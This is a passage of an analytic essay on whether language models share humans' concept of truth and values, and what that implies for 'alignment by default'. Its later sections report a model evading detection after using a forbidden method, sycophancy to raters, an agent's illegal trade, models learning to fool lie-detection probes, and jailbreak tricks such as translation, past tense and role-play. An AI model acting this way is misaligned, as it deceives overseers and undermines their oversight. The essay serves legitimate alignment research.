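Steering can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied a related method, patching, which copies an activation's position along a direction from one run of the model to another. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but would make the model answer "true" if it were 1. Patching a false statement's activation, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a true one, (1, 0), gives (0, 1). The model now answers "true", even though neither number normally affects its answer.

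Copying the whole activation avoids this problem, because (1, 0) leaves the second number at 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, therefore recommend it as the baseline. In one test on film reviews, a trained direction moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. The rest of the activation normally limits how far the answer moves, and training had selected a direction without that limiting effect. Across many tasks, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding the largest possible effect.

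The cone study also rewarded directions for switching answers, so its high rates show that these directions can change an answer, but not that the model normally uses them to answer. Marks and Tegmark's result is less vulnerable to this objection because they derived their directions from statements, without any reward for changing answers. They had also already changed the model's verdicts on statements about cities by copying whole activations at the same tokens.

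Steering can also fail even when the model uses the feature. The strength or layer may be wrong, or the direction may separate examples well but steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the direction that best separated two kinds of conflicting instructions steered poorly, with a peak score of 0.156 compared with 0.530 for an average of several probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correct answers. All changed the output, but none consistently made it more accurate.

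A truth direction may also overlap with other computations. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) estimated that 88% of the signal distinguishing failures was shared with processing the model needed for the task. Erasing it reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Pushing along such a direction could do enough harm to hide any benefit.

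Redundancy creates a different problem, especially for erasure. If a model stores the same information in several places, removing one copy may change nothing. Makelov and colleagues also note that normally inactive components can take over when an intervention removes a feature. Ying and colleagues found at least five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across their domains, so the general signal may well have spare copies.

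### What if the general direction does little work?

The direction that separates true from false in the most kinds of statement looks most like the human concept of truth. If that direction has little influence on the model's answers, a probe that finds it would reveal a pattern in the model without showing that the model has a single concept of truth.

Ying and colleagues' results make this a real possibility but are too weak to establish it. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what the activations encode, whether or not the directions affect the output. That definition suits a lie detector, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a belief, let alone a concept of truth, because Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief require that the model use the representation. Marks and Tegmark's city direction affected verdicts on an unrelated subject, so at least a moderately general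 signal seems to have some effect on the model's answers.

To show convincingly that a model uses the feature, researchers would first fit a truth direction to plain statements on many subjects, and settle on it before any steering. They could then use it to shift the model's activations for "Chicago is in Canada" towards "true" and ask which currency people in Chicago use. If the model now treats the statement as true, it should answer Canadian dollars, although the question never mentions truth. It should also answer "no" when asked whether the statement is false, and its answers about other cities should not change. Steering with random directions, or with a direction that tracks how likely the text is, should have much weaker effects.

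If the model uses a single concept of truth, erasing the feature and any spare copies of it should make the model worse at judging statements on every subject while leaving its other abilities largely intact. If it could still judge statements about arithmetic but not about geography, that would suggest separate mechanisms.

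## If the concept were shared, how much would that support alignment by default?

If language models passed all these tests and turned out to share the human concept of truth, alignment by default would still require them to share other human concepts, including those about what people value. Later training would also have to make the models act on those concepts.

### From settled facts to contested values

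Truth about settled facts is unusually easy to learn from text because examples are everywhere and, in Ravfogel and colleagues' account, distinguishing true statements from false ones helps a network predict what comes next. Contested values may offer neither advantage. A passage that condemns capital punishment will probably continue with other opinions common among people who condemn it, so identifying the speaker's group helps a network predict the text much more than representing which group is right.

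A shared concept of truth would not settle moral questions. By Tarski's schema, "Eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong. A vegetarian and a butcher can both accept this and still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. In the same way, a model could use the word "true" exactly as people do and have very different values.

The transfer that Ying and colleagues found between factual and ethical statements seems to connect facts with values. They took the ethical statements from a collection that deliberately leaves out moral dilemmas. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) by paying people to write pairs of short scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. Several workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded those that divided opinion. They also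 avoided topics such as mercy killing. The contributors were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, although agreement with annotators in India was 93.9%.

The transfer shows that the decoded signal extends beyond descriptions of the physical world. A probe trained on ordinary facts also predicts whether "This is wrong" is the expected verdict on an action, so the model must have information about what people condemn. But because the collection contains only scenarios on which people agree, "this is wrong" and "people consider this wrong" always have the same label. What people consider wrong is an ordinary fact about society, so the probe may transfer simply because the model represents these items as more facts.

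People agree less about harder moral cases. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), three annotators judged whether actions broke moral rules, and all agreed on 83% of the questions about clear scenarios but only 70% of those about ambiguous ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a worldwide study of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Most people wanted to save more lives, but other preferences differed between three large clusters of countries. When researchers gave such dilemmas to language models, the answers depended partly on the language of the prompt. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

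Models seem to represent what makes a dilemma difficult. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports probes for 15 kinds of dilemma, each a conflict between two basic moral concerns, with an average accuracy of 94.2% in base models. But recognising that loyalty and fairness conflict in a case is much easier than deciding how much weight to give each, and people's values differ in the weights they give.

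Even when people and models reach the same verdict, their reasons can differ. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 moral scenarios and, for some of them, to choose the principles behind each judgement from a list that included harm, honesty and respect. The best three models matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' principles by dividing the number both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. For everyday moral scenarios, the average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between people, and 0.69 between the three leading models.

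Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement in verdicts is not alignment. That is right in principle, but the gap between 0.35 and 0.42 is modest, since people often disagree about the reasons too. The similarity between the models is more striking. It suggests that they share a moral outlook that may not match any particular group of people's, although the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

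### The warning from image classifiers

Freiesleben's discussion of non-human concepts draws partly on two findings about image classifiers. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that these networks rely more on complex textures than on shape. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that they also rely on patterns that people don't use but that reliably predict the correct label, even in new photographs. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features because tiny changes to an image can disrupt them. For example, noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. A person who noticed a gibbon-like texture would still judge the animal by its shape.

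The comparison with truth probes holds in one important respect, since wide acceptance goes with truth in almost every simple sentence, just as a texture typical of sweaters goes with sweaters in almost every photograph.

The analogy between image classifiers and language models fails because they learn differently. An image classifier only has to label pictures, which doesn't require it to represent a panda as people do. A language model has to predict text that people wrote using human concepts, including their arguments and corrections about what is true. Freiesleben expects networks that generate data to have richer concepts than those that only classify it. The features most likely to stand in for truth in a language model, such as consensus or a speaker's credibility, are also human concepts. If a model relied on one of these instead of truth, the mistake would be easier to recognise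 than a classifier's reliance on textures people can't see.

### Does it help that many models have the feature?

Vicidomini found similar arrangements of truth directions in 14 small models. Because all 14 learned from human writing, they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence that truth is a natural abstraction.

Comparisons between language and vision models partly avoid this problem. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that as networks grow and take on more tasks, fewer representations will work for all the tasks, and that networks also tend to find simple solutions. Colour is an encouraging example, because the similarities between colours that models learn from text alone resemble both human perception and the patterns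 in photographs.

Huh and colleagues measured convergence using captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They then did the same for its caption with a language model. The score is the average fraction of items the two lists share, counting a picture and its own caption as a match. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten, that is an average of 1.6 items in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on the study's 1,024 pairs, so the overlap is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

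In 2026, several papers challenged the hypothesis:

- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap collapses as the number of pairs grows, unless the lists grow in proportion. Two models might both group dogs with dogs, for example, without agreeing on which dogs are most alike.
- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares similarity scores with those for randomly paired inputs. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) summarises the result, measures of overall structure largely lose their upward trend with model size, while agreement about near neighbours keeps it.
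- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data.

The first two results conflict on whether coarse or fine structure survives, so the extent of convergence is unsettled. The third is a reason to be cautious about similarity scores, but architecture alone cannot explain truth features, since Bao and colleagues' probes did little better than chance on a model with random weights. Shared data is a more serious rival explanation than architecture.

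A theoretical result shows how the data could produce the same pattern in separate networks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a small network that learns about objects with two properties, shape and colour. They took the direction from circles to squares among red objects and compared it with the same direction among blue ones. If the two coincide, a probe for shape trained on red objects will work on blue ones. After long training, the cosine between them is

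α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y measure how much particular combinations of shape and colour matter, relative to shape alone, in the network's inputs and in its training targets. If both are 0.25, α is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If both are 0.01, α is about 0.98. The network's starting weights don't appear in the formula, so different networks of this kind would reach the same value from the same data. Language models are far more complicated, but similar truth directions in several of them may likewise reflect similar training conditions.

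Images cannot provide the missing independent evidence about truth. A photograph of snow may be evidence that snow is white, but it contains no sentence that could be true or false. Huh and colleagues similarly acknowledge that no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They add that developers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could cause convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar representations may reflect spurious correlations instead of one underlying reality. For truth, the best available comparison is between models trained on very different bodies of text, and even those texts would have a human origin.

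### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how little we can learn from a successful probe alone. Suppose a truth feature can only be a shared concept of truth, a record of consensus or a model of the speaker's persona, and we start by giving each reading a probability of 1/3. Every probability in this example is invented.

All three readings make a successful probe very likely, at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. To update, we multiply each reading's starting probability by the probability it gave to the result, then divide by the total so that the answers add up to 1. Since the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the shared concept ends up at

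0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.34.

Suppose the feature also passes a test that separates the readings better, such as still tracking the facts when experts are wrong and the speaker is unreliable, but the model has enough information to identify them. The probability of a pass is 0.8 under the shared-concept reading, 0.1 under the consensus reading and 0.2 under the persona reading.

| Reading | At the start | Predicts a successful probe | After a successful probe | Predicts a pass on the harder test | After both |
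|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Consensus | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Persona | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The successful probe barely changes anything because all the readings expected it. The harder test more than doubles the probability of a shared concept.

Repeating the easy test on more models would not make up the difference. Even if successful probes on 14 models were fully independent, the probabilities would be only about 0.40 for the shared concept, 0.40 for consensus and 0.19 for the persona reading. The persona reading would slowly become less likely, but the shared concept would gain no advantage over consensus, because each result is as likely under one as under the other.

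Even strong evidence for a shared concept would not show how later training affects the model's use of it, and most of the uncertainty in Wentworth's estimates is about that step.

### Having a concept and being guided by it

A con artist needs a good grasp of what is true and what people want in order to defraud them. A model could likewise represent truth or human values accurately and use that knowledge to pursue something else. Training for prediction corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but a model doesn't have to care about people to predict what they will write.

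The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* discusses Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Mythos model had occasionally solved a problem by a forbidden method and then solved it again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The model must have used some information about which method was forbidden to hide what it had done, but that information didn't stop it from breaking the rule. The essay compares such behaviour to a professional cutting corners under pressure, and concludes that models inherit the whole moral range of human beings, not just the best of it.

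The optimists' best answer is that later training can easily target a concept the model already has. Quintin Pope argues this in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a common analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Pope explains this by arguing that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it and instead gave them desires that usually led to it, such as the desire for sex. An AI trained on human text, by contrast, learns about human values directly, so training can attach its behaviour to an existing concept.

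This is a good reply to the analogy, but a model that has many human concepts also has many that it could easily learn to aim for. Suppose raters reward a model for answers they consider true, and they are wrong about 20 answers out of 1,000. A model that always told the truth would be rewarded for 980 answers, while one that told raters what they already believed would be rewarded for all 1,000. If both concepts are equally easy to use, the model earns more reward by using the wrong one. Ying and colleagues found a mild version of this behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, which gave up its own answer to agree with an expert user on 8.5% of science and mathematics questions.

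The blogger agarriga is more optimistic, arguing in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn good and bad from human text and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after receiving inside information. Strongly discouraging this in the instructions cut the rate to almost 0%, but strongly encouraging it raised the rate to almost 100%, so the model seems to have been following its instructions rather than its concept of wrongdoing. This is better evidence for agarriga's thesis that models do what their developers intend than for the claim that they have human values.

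In a second example, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave rewarded a model for answers that lie-detection probes classed as honest, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. Information decoded from a model can therefore help make it more honest. However, this kind of training "can induce honesty or evasion", as the paper's title puts it, because a model may also learn to fool the detector. Training against a probe is also a special technical measure, so its success would be evidence that truth features are useful for alignment, not that alignment happens by default.

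Human concepts that are easy for training to target can also make it go badly wrong, as in emergent misalignment. Qureshi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans discusses a model that, after small changes to its training data, proposed Hitler's cabinet as guests for a historical dinner party. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) notes that even a seemingly harmless training task can have such effects. A plausible explanation is that "behave like a bad person" is also a simple human concept, and it fits the new examples. Pope may be right that training can easily attach behaviour to human concepts, but we can't infer from this which concept training will select.

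### Do jailbreaks count against alignment by default?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. In February 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* used jailbreaks to test the optimists' case. If training can attach behaviour to any human concept, it should work for "Don't help people cause serious harm", a simple rule that is common in human text and that AI companies have strong reasons to enforce. Yet people have got round the rule by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or hiding it in a computer file. Anyone who understood the rule and wanted to follow it would recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe in all these forms. The post concludes that models know the rule but have learned to act on narrower cues.

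One reply is that many jailbreaks deceive the model. If a user claims that a late grandmother used to recite a recipe for napalm as a lullaby, the model may reason that repeating it would comfort the user and do no harm. Its moral judgement could be sound even though it was foolish to believe the story. Such a trick works only if the model responds to moral reasons, so its success is some evidence for the optimists.

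Another reply is that some jailbreak prompts tell the model to play a character with no rules, so the helpful assistant persona may be well aligned but no longer the one answering. Jeremy Andreoletti responded that alignment by default would then require training both to produce a good persona and to keep the model in that persona. Jailbreaks are strong evidence that training has not reliably kept the model in a good persona, and weaker evidence that it has not produced one.

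*Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* argues that jailbreaks are misuse by clever users, not a failure of the model's own aims. People also get tricked into acting against their values. This is a fair objection to treating jailbreaks as proof that a model secretly wants to cause harm, but it doesn't explain why changing the tense of a request should matter to a model guided by the concept of harm.

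The simplest jailbreaks are therefore the most informative. Translating a harmful request into another language adds no false excuse and needn't give the model a character to play. If the model understands the translated request and still complies, its refusals must depend on something narrower than the harm itself. Some jailbreaks are strings of apparent gibberish, which resemble the invisible noise that makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

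More capable models may fall for fewer tricks, as agarriga expects, but the research the blogger cites is mixed. Larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak without explicit safety training, although they learned more efficiently from training on attacks. Even according to the February post, solving jailbreaks after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.
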